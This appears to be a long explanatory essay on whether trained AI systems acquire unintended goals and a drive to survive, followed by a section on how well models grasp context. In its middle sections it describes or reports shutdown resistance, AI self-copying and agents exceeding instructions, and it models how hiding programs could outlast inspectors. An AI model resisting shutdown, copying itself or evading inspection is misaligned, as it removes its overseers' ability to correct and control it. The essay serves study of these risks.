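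Hubinger and colleagues had used the same comparison, citing people who decide not to have children. They called it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such a mismatch can occur, but did not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny. *Reward is not the optimization target* draws a less alarming conclusion from the comparison. If selection for descendants did not produce creatures that mainly want descendants, training on reward need not produce systems that mainly want reward. The comparison supports the claim that goals can differ from the training objective, but gives little evidence about whether those goals will be dangerous.

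Quintin Pope objects that evolution and AI training pass on different things. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* mainly answers the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human civilisation did. He points out that the animals of one generation take many billions of learning steps between them and then die, losing what they learned, whereas gradient descent keeps the result of each step in the weights. The same difference matters for goals. Evolution could adjust only the genome, so animals had to acquire particular goals during their lifetimes, while gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. If a robot starts hiding cups during training and somebody notices, the next round of training can correct it directly.

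Early humans also could not have wanted to maximise copies of their genes, because nobody had the concept of a gene. A pretrained model already has concepts such as tidiness and privacy, so training can attach a goal to the right one. That is a considerable advantage over evolution, though the model also has the concept of pleasing a rater, and training could attach the goal to that instead. Another difference is that people who use contraception grew up knowing about it, so they resemble networks trained in a new environment more than the CoinRun network, whose environment changed after its training had ended.

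Some differences between evolution and AI training make AI look worse. Natural selection still operates, so if wanting children is partly heritable, the desire should become more common now that sex no longer reliably leads to children. A deployed model's weights mostly stay fixed, and its goals will change only if somebody retrains it. Our ancestors also lived through a very wide range of conditions, whereas a model's training may include nothing like the situation it later faces.

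It is not clear that humans are a bad result by evolution's measure, since there are about 8 billion of us. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that birth rates in many countries are now too low to replace the population. But we cannot infer from one species how often training will produce the wrong goal, or how far wrong it will be. CoinRun shows that a mismatch can happen in machines, and experiments that vary the training, such as those with randomly placed coins, are a better guide to when it will happen.

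### A goal of the system or of a role

Suppose the household robot hides broken cups because training has given it the character of a nervous servant. The goal might belong to the robot itself or only to the character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this question for language models. At one extreme, the network has alien aims and uses the assistant character as a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant but has no aims of its own, so all the goals belong to the character.

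A network that has learned only how to choose characters falls between these extremes. A company might reward an assistant for keeping users talking, and the network might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed likely to leave. Even if none of the characters wanted a longer conversation, the system would still tend to prolong conversations as circumstances changed, so by the definition used here the goal would belong to the system, not to any of its characters.

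Marks and colleagues expect training mostly to reuse characters, because a network that can already imitate someone who pursues goals would gain little from learning that skill again. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning can also create goals from nothing, as it did in programs that learned Go without human examples. Characters could therefore predict a model's behavior less well after longer reinforcement learning on tasks unlike anything in human text.

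One way to tell the two apart is to look for the assistant's preferences where the assistant is not speaking. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user is about to flip a coin and will give the model a harmless probability problem if it lands heads, or a request to help with mass poisoning if it lands tails. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made to continue the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the model strongly favoured the outcome the assistant would prefer, while the pretrained network it was built from typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

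Post-training had therefore changed more than what the network writes as the assistant. The network may have preferences of its own, or it may only have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the assistant would want. However, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file, which is some evidence against hidden aims. Marks and colleagues do not think these results decide between the views.

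Changing the role would be another test, but the test has to include the right cues. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and others in which models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their harmful training. A goal that seems to be gone may therefore reappear when the right cue is present. This fits Drexler's claim that learned patterns depend on context, but his claim that they are easy to modify is less well supported. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after harmful training, and none of them removed the disposition.

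A goal learned by imitation can still be the learner's own. Children copy their parents' manners at first because the parents are watching, and the manners become their own when they keep them up alone, among strangers and when doing so is difficult. The robot's owner could test it similarly by having it act in turn as a butler, a playmate for the children and a night watchman, and arranging for a cup to break each time. If it hid the pieces only as the butler, the goal would belong to that role. If it hid them in every role, and kept doing so when it made its other work harder, the roles would explain little about why it hid them.

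## Whether an AI that did not evolve would seek to survive

A mouse struggles when a cat catches it because mice that didn't struggle left fewer descendants. A household robot did not evolve this way, so it may have no reason to resist being switched off. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in 2019. Boudry's forum essay *The Selfish Machine* quotes LeCun as saying that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", and that their intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply any.

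The argument shows that AI systems lack the evolutionary history that gave animals their drive to survive, but it doesn't rule out other sources, and critics have proposed two. A system might try to avoid being shut down because it couldn't finish its work otherwise, or AI systems might become subject to natural selection.

### What training rewards

Drexler argues in detail against expecting AI to have a survival drive by default. In *The Resource Frame*, he contrasts two ways of thinking about advanced AI. The "creature frame" treats a capable AI as a kind of animal, a single agent that persists, pursues its own goals and resists constraints. The "resource frame" treats AI as a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct.

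He thinks the idea of AI as a creature appeals to us because every intelligence we have met so far evolved. An organism has to maintain its body and act on its surroundings, and its lineage ends if it doesn't reproduce. An AI system doesn't need to do any of this, because engineers can copy it, update it and start it when there is work to do. Evolution also selects among whole organisms for traits that keep them alive long enough to breed, whereas developers select parameters and designs for usefulness and do not usually reward a system for continuing to exist.

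Drexler adds that lasting knowledge doesn't require a lasting individual. Suppose a company's thousand robots pool their knowledge every night, so that when one learns that a drawer sticks, all of them get the information. The company could then scrap any one robot without losing that knowledge. He also points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

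But training can reward staying on in a more limited way. Suppose the tidying robot trains in one-hour sessions, and only the points it earns within a session affect its weights. It gains nothing by staying on for the next session, but it loses points if somebody switches it off halfway through this one. If children in the training houses sometimes press the switch, and the robot gets more done when it keeps out of their reach, training will strengthen that habit. The robot would then have a learned motive that helps it stay on, but no general wish to survive. Animals also stay alive largely through separate motives, such as hunger and fear.

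Drexler allows for cases like this. He calls goal-seeking "contingent" when it arises from particular conditions, which can include reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of people, and designs that maintain goals over time. He also argues that the burden of proof is on those who expect danger, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs do not. That standard is fair for deciding whether safe AI is possible, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen if companies choose other designs because customers want agents that can work for days unattended.

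### Staying on as a means to an end

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* quotes a prediction that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. He wrote that, unless built otherwise, AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation", because survival is useful for reaching almost any goal. Stuart Russell makes the same point by saying that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a wide range of final goals would give a system the same instrumental goals, including staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping its present goals.

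The sum of discounted rewards shows when the argument applies. Suppose a robot earns 1 point at every step while it is on. If it stays on indefinitely, it can expect

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

points. Its owner is about to switch it off for good, and it could block the switch at a cost of 15 points. If γ is 0.9, staying on is worth only 10 points, so the robot does better to let the owner switch it off. If γ is 0.99, staying on is worth 100 points, and the robot gains 85 by blocking the switch. The robots have the same abilities and the same task, and neither has any fear of death. They differ only in how much later rewards count.

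The calculation assumes that the robot chooses its actions for their effect on the goal. A program that can explain why staying on would help with tidying, but doesn't act on the explanation, will not resist shutdown. Drexler stresses that Bostrom's argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, and says that many discussions omit this condition. The calculation also assumes that the goal extends beyond shutdown and doesn't already include obeying the switch. If the robot's goal is to tidy until its owner says stop, stopping when told is part of the goal. A robot in an assistance game may also have reason to accept shutdown.

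For the robot to have an instrumental reason to survive, its survival must also affect whether the cups get put away. If an identical robot will take over at once, the cups will still get put away, and the first robot has no instrumental reason to prefer doing it itself. But if engineers plan to retrain it to ignore cups, it has a reason to resist, even though it would keep running. The argument therefore predicts that a system will protect its goal, and will protect itself only when the goal depends on its survival. A mouse, by contrast, tries to stay alive whether or not there are other mice.

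Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls the argument from instrumental goals weak and speculative. He points out that chess computers now far outplay every grandmaster but have not become harder to control. This refutes the idea that skill alone produces a wish to survive. But it is a poor test of Omohundro's argument, because a chess program plans only moves on the board, and none of those moves could prevent it from being switched off. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with such "situational awareness".

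In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that they cannot set aside, that persist across contexts and that belong to a coherent self. Digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. That is true, but a robot that does nothing between jobs might still resist being interrupted during one. Omohundro's argument requires only that the robot has a goal while it is working.

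Agents built for long tasks come closer to meeting these conditions than chatbots do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The result was 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. To finish a long task, an agent usually has to keep pursuing the same outcome after some attempts fail, so it has a goal at least while it works. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked. If so, the agents went far beyond their instructions to get something useful for their task, and survival was at most a minor motive.

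An agent that can do a long task does not necessarily have a lasting goal. Once it has finished a 16-hour job, it may have no goal left to protect. Goals are more likely to last in a system that carries them from one job to the next. Rana and Singh (2026) mention recent work on an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. If the household robot wrote itself a note to keep the hallway clear at all times, that aim could outlast the instruction that led to it and give the robot a reason to keep running. Current agents plausibly act on goals during a task, but whether they have standing goals depends on the memory and instructions their developers give them. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, though researchers disagree about why.

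### Natural selection and domestication

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will shape AI systems even though engineers build them. AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later versions. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and let them make more and more decisions. He thinks these agents will tend to deceive and seek power, and that people will be unable to compete with them, as happened in Go, where programs took years to match people but soon far surpassed them.

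*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less interpretable successor counts as selfish, whatever it was trying to do. A commenter on the forum post *AI and Evolution* points out that evolutionary selfishness need not involve selfish motives. Parents usually care about their child for its own sake, and their care also helps spread their genes. Selection could therefore increase AI's influence at our expense without producing any AI that wants to survive. That might be disastrous, but it would not mean that the household robot would resist being switched off.

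Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that it will therefore produce selfish creatures. Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between natural selection and breeding, because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich answer that the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will spread. Most wild animals look after themselves first, but people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, partly by killing or not breeding from those that attacked people. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

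A domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted aggressive dogs, and an army might breed AI systems to kill efficiently. But competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well, but they reply that dog breeders produced docile dogs without knowing about DNA.

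An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide any selfish aims until it was safe to act on them, just as a cleverer animal might have deceived its breeders. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is in danger of being circular, because the AI must already be selfish before it has anything to hide. Their objection works if selfishness can only come from selection, but it could also start from instrumental goals, which they leave outside the scope of their paper. A robot that wanted to finish its work might learn to hide its readiness to block its off switch, and its makers would then unknowingly keep the versions that hid it best. The selection and instrumental-goal arguments for expecting a survival drive are therefore stronger together than either is alone.

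### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on what they call *evolvable AI*. They define it in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their *breeder scenario*, people decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction. In their *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

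The breeder scenario already exists in systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a language model rewrites a coding agent taken from an archive and the new version attempts a set of programming problems. Agents that do well are more likely to become parents of later versions. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are edging closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people still decide what succeeds, because they chose the problems.

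The evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes mostly from simulations. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and Ray gave them no goals. Some evolved into parasites, which saved resources by leaving out the instructions for copying and using their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. Tierra shows that selection readily produces selfish behaviour, but not that it produces a wish to survive, because these programs were far too simple to want anything.

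Copying alone is not enough for programs to evolve. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, notes that computer viruses and worms copy themselves but do not evolve, because they generally lack a source of heritable variation. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched 3 billion random sequences of instructions and found 170 that could copy themselves. Most of the 170 could evolve further, but some could not. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recounts how Minsky and McCarthy once tried to persuade its writer that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay argues that this can't happen unless computers learn to copy themselves without any human help and keep getting better at it.

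Müller and his co-authors also doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeders selected traits that did not help animals escape human control. Giving more milk, for example, does not help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. This seems right about ability, but a system would also need a reason to escape. Selecting for intelligence therefore makes any survival motive more dangerous, but does not explain where the motive would come from.

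The other main disagreement concerns AI models that anyone can download and modify. Many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions of these models spread, and Müller and his co-authors say this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that it is still breeding, but with many breeders, as it was for medieval crops and dogs. He argues that if some people select AI systems for fraud or for keeping users hooked, the harm comes from what those people want.

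Darwin described a case between these two, unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without meaning to change the breed. Suppose thousands of owners choose among control programs for a household robot and find it hard to delete one that seems hurt by the idea. None of them wants a program that resists deletion, but programs that seem hurt will last longer and more people will copy them. Boudry could call this breeding, since human preferences decide the outcome. But it would still favour a trait that keeps the program in existence, so human control of copying does not guarantee that selection will remove such traits.

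In a short commentary in the same journal in July 2026, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but thought the original paper overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding could go wrong, because testers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. If a robot did something disastrous once in every 100,000 visits, a test of 1,000 visits would have a 99% chance of missing the problem. Yet a fleet of 1,000 robots, each making one visit a day, would average a disaster every 100 days. Boudry replied, correctly, that dog breeders also judged by outward traits. But a vicious dog is in only one place at a time, whereas the same faulty program would be running in a thousand houses.

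The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but they say it makes an ecosystem possible. That is a good reason to take the scenario seriously. But to keep running, a copy needs computers and electricity that somebody pays for or doesn't notice it using. Müller and colleagues acknowledged in their April paper that people still provide this upkeep.

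Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how to justify precaution. Müller and colleagues argue that when society could collapse, regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this reasoning ignores the harm of going without a technology, citing opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency.

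### How fast a variant could spread

Boudry thinks that blind selection would need thousands of generations to produce a desire for self-preservation or dominance. A simple calculation shows how long selection takes to spread one variant that already exists. Suppose 0.1% of a large population of programs have a variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation than the rest. There is 1 program with the variant for every 999 without it, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.01. The variant reaches half the population after n generations, where

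1.01ⁿ = 999, so n = ln 999 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 694

With a 10% advantage, it takes about 72 generations. If a company released a new generation every month, 694 generations would take nearly 58 years. Programs that copied themselves every hour would go through that many in 29 days.

The calculation is the same whatever the variant does. A 1% advantage will spread better tidying if a company copies the robots that tidy best, but it may spread better hiding if programs copy themselves onto any computer they can reach. The same trait can spread in one setting and die out in another. Suppose programs that hide from inspectors leave 10% more copies than other programs when nobody is looking, but inspectors find and delete 20% of the hiders in each generation. The ratio of hiders to other programs is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, each generation, and the hiders dwindle. If the inspectors catch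 only 5%, the ratio is multiplied by 1.045, and the hiders reach half the population in about 157 generations.

Deleting programs can also favour those that are hardest to delete, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A sweep that removes 99% of ordinary self-copying programs but only 90% of those that hide well leaves 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the ratio of hiders to the rest becomes ten times larger. If hiders start as 0.1% of the population, they make up about half of it after three sweeps. But if there were a million programs at the start and none copied themselves between sweeps, only about two would be left. Resistance becomes a serious problem when the survivors have time to multiply.

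Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. These comparisons are useful, but most computer viruses depend on human programmers to improve them, while a population of capable agents that could rewrite themselves would not.

### What would turn breeding into an ecosystem

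Boudry and Friederich argue that Darwinian evolution is a matter of degree. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, which compares a population with a standard case of natural selection along several dimensions. One dimension is how faithfully parents pass on their traits. Another is whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. A third is how smooth the "fitness landscape" is. In a smooth landscape, small changes usually make small differences to success, so improvements can build up gradually. In their view, the most important difference between AI and wild evolution is that intelligent agents direct the development of AI.

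Applied to household robots, these dimensions suggest several changes that would move a population from breeding toward an ecosystem.

| Feature | Breeding | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The company approves every release | Programs copy themselves, and nobody can reliably stop them |
| Variation | Engineers plan and test changes | Programs alter their own prompts, memories or weights |
| Inheritance | The company decides what the next version keeps | Copies keep most of what their parents acquired |
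| Success | Owners and developers choose what to keep | A program's own behaviour wins it computing time, money or storage |

Whether an AI would seek to survive depends most on control of its copying. A robot that can rewrite its own memory but cannot copy itself may acquire a lasting goal, but it will have no descendants. If programs could copy themselves exactly but never change, selection would have little effect after the best of them had taken over. Digital copying can be almost free of errors, so most variation would have to come from other sources, such as further training or programs that edit themselves.

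Two of the dimensions are less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich suggest. They argue that natural selection is weaker when developers borrow improvements from one another, because lines of descent become tangled. But bacteria also pass genes to one another, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. A borrowed module that helped AI programs avoid deletion could likewise spread through otherwise unrelated systems. Boudry and Friederich also argue that a highly intelligent AI would plan its own successors and so escape blind selection. That may be true, but it is little reassurance if the AI designs those successors to keep its present goals, as Bostrom predicts.

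Rana and Singh propose that regulators ask whether a system "can become a lineage". They would check whether it can create copies or new instances of itself, whether its changes persist in them, how it can vary, what pressures determine which variants last, and what access it has to the outside world. This would be more informative than testing its intelligence, because the programs in Tierra became parasites without being intelligent.

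### What would settle the question

Experiments could test the argument from instrumental goals by giving agents long tasks and varying whether shutdown would stop them from finishing and what would replace them. Some agents would learn that shutdown was due before they could finish, and others that it was due afterwards. Some would learn that an identical copy would take over, and others that the replacement would pursue a different goal. If agents resisted shutdown only when it threatened the task, and not when a copy could finish it, they would be treating survival as a means of completing the task. If they still resisted after finishing, with no other goal left to achieve, they would seem to have learned a motive to keep themselves running.

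Researchers would also need to compare models trained with and without stories about machines that fear being switched off. If only the models trained on those stories resisted shutdown, that would support Drexler's view that such behaviour is imitation. If capable agents with standing goals consistently accepted shutdown without being trained to, even when they understood that it would defeat those goals, that would be strong evidence for LeCun's view that machines do not seek to survive by default.

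Evidence of natural selection would have to come from populations. A single program that copies itself onto another computer meets only one of the conditions. To show that evolution was happening, researchers would have to find copies that kept running without anyone's approval, passed on their changes and, over many generations, became harder to delete. Rana and Singh want developers to record how prompts, memories, tools and merged models descend from earlier ones. These records would let researchers see whether a trait like hiding from inspectors was becoming more common, and whether people had chosen it.

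## What current systems grasp of context, and where they fail

An agent can protect a goal, whether its own or its owner's, only if it can tell what in its situation is relevant to that goal. Models trained on human text often behave as though they can. They may have learned what matters in the situations people write about, or only what people usually say about them. Either would produce the same behaviour until circumstances changed.

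Suppose the household robot has to clear away anything containing peanuts before an allergic guest arrives. The owner keeps screws in an old jar labelled "peanuts" and has baited a mousetrap under the guest's chair with peanut butter. A robot that had only learned to connect allergies with labels would remove the jar and leave the trap. Testers need cases like this, where understanding and imitation lead to different actions, but have found them hard to construct.

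### Trophies and suitcases

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of paired sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar can't explain the difference, but people understand it from their experience of packing things. Such pairs are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an earlier example. They were proposed in the hope that a program could not find the answers by counting which words occur together.

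In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. Three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on tens of thousands of similar problems, and it scored 90% on the best-known collection of schemas.

Some of the schemas had shortcuts. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can answer "the roof" because people write about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. The schemas had also been on the web for years, so they could have been in the models' training data. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that scores dropped when a model got credit only for answering both sentences of a pair correctly. Davis, Morgenstern and others concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that programs had beaten the test without acquiring the common sense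 it was meant to require.

They were right that the test had failed, but a shortcut only makes a high score weak evidence of understanding. A system that could have used the shortcut may still understand, just as a student who saw the exam paper beforehand may still know the subject.

### What text alone can teach

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much text it is trained on. They took meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language, and a model trained only on text is given only the words. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns the patterns in castaways' messages and starts answering them. It can reply well enough while the conversation stays familiar. But when a castaway who is being chased by a bear grabs some sticks and asks how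 to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

Current language models give sensible answers to questions like the castaway's. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, whereas a model has read millions of descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. The octopus's failure therefore seems to come as much from how little language it had encountered as from having only words. Bender and Koller could answer that a model still doesn't know what a bear is, even if it gives good advice about bears.

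Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. People understand "unicorn" without seeing one because they know how it differs from a horse. This seems right for much of what a host needs to know about allergies, such as that they can be fatal and that sauces can contain hidden ingredients. Knowing how concepts relate helps less with recognising peanut butter in a mousetrap. But many current models also train on images, and Bender and Koller allowed that a model could learn meaning from text combined with data about the world.

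Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) defend a broader version of the sceptical view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe a language model's output as a random walk on a graph of words, in which the model picks each next word using probabilities set by the context. They conclude that a model has no beliefs or representation of the world, and that more data only refines the probabilities. They say that because a transcript leaves out tone of voice, a model may treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. They acknowledge that newer models recognise tone better, though typically less well than people do.

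The random walk describes what a model produces, but not how it calculates the probabilities. Someone dictating a letter also produces one word after another. We could draw the same kind of graph for them, but it wouldn't show whether they had the recipient in mind. To find out whether a model represents anything beyond words, researchers have to look inside it.

### A board inside a network

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with Othello-GPT, the network trained on written records of Othello games. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The network was trained to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of squares. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. The researchers also trained a network without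 any games that began with one of the four opening moves. When they tested it on games that did begin with that move, only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal, so it could not have been repeating games from its training data.

They then trained a *probe*, a second small network that takes the first one's internal activity as input, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when the first network was untrained.

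A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity until the probe read one disc as flipped. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Judged against that board, its list of legal moves contained an average of 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network's representation of the board was simpler than it had first seemed, because it recorded discs as "mine" or "theirs", according to whose turn it was, rather than as black or white.

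These experiments refute the claim that training on sequences can never produce a representation of what the sequences are about, though it is less clear how tidy that representation is. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) presents evidence that the network builds its representation of the board from many small rules, each covering particular squares and moves. Such rules can work almost perfectly for 64 squares after training on 20 million games, but a house has far more combinations, and a system would get far less practice with each.

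### Accurate predictions from the wrong map

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained only on the shortest routes almost always gave legal turns, and a probe could read the taxi's current junction from the network's activity about nine times out of ten. But when two routes ended at the same junction, the network allowed the same onward turns for both, as it should, only about a tenth of the time. The street map the researchers reconstructed from its directions included streets that don't exist and some that would have to pass over others.

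The faulty map did little harm until the taxi had to leave its route. With a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn, the proportion of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random walks through the city had a much more accurate map and coped well with detours. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games passed these tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Varied experience helped here, as it did when designers moved the coin in CoinRun. The robot that trains only in well-run households could have the same problem as the taxi network trained only on shortest routes.

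A second study by Vafa and colleagues, in 2025, used planets. Their network learned to predict orbits in simulated solar systems with great accuracy. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet, which in Newton's law is

force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formulas that best fitted the network's answers looked nothing like this, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula. The network had learned the shapes of orbits without learning what produces them. That is enough to say where a planet will be next week, but it gives no help with a related question that depends on gravity.

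Chat models can show a similar gap between knowing a concept and using it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write an example of it or edit a text to fit it. Their accuracy at judging whether given examples fit the concept was roughly midway between perfect and guessing. One model explained a rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

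Mancoridis and colleagues point out that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one, so a teacher needn't check that separately. If models misunderstand in other ways, a high score on a human exam doesn't show that they understand the material. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the argument about exams still applies to current systems.

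### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 puzzle games that come closest to testing whether a player can work out what matters without being told. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover this, along with what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so having read about the world is little help. The first level of each game is easy, and random play almost never wins a later one.

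The foundation keeps most of the games private because it believes models had become familiar with its earlier puzzles. In one test of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 received only numbers, but it reasoned about green and magenta and matched each number to the colour the puzzles use for it.

The score measures how quickly a player learns:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the human benchmark for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose that a system finishes three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions, when people need 10 for each, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

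(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15 ≈ 11%

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level the first time they saw it. The 100% therefore means that somebody solved each game, but a typical person wouldn't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%.

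When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

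### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A model needs software, called a *harness*, to show it the screen, pass on its moves and give it any record of its past. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other, the "Provider Adapter", also kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories into summaries.

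| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. TNW also notes that Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort, so remembering evidently mattered more than thinking longer before each move.

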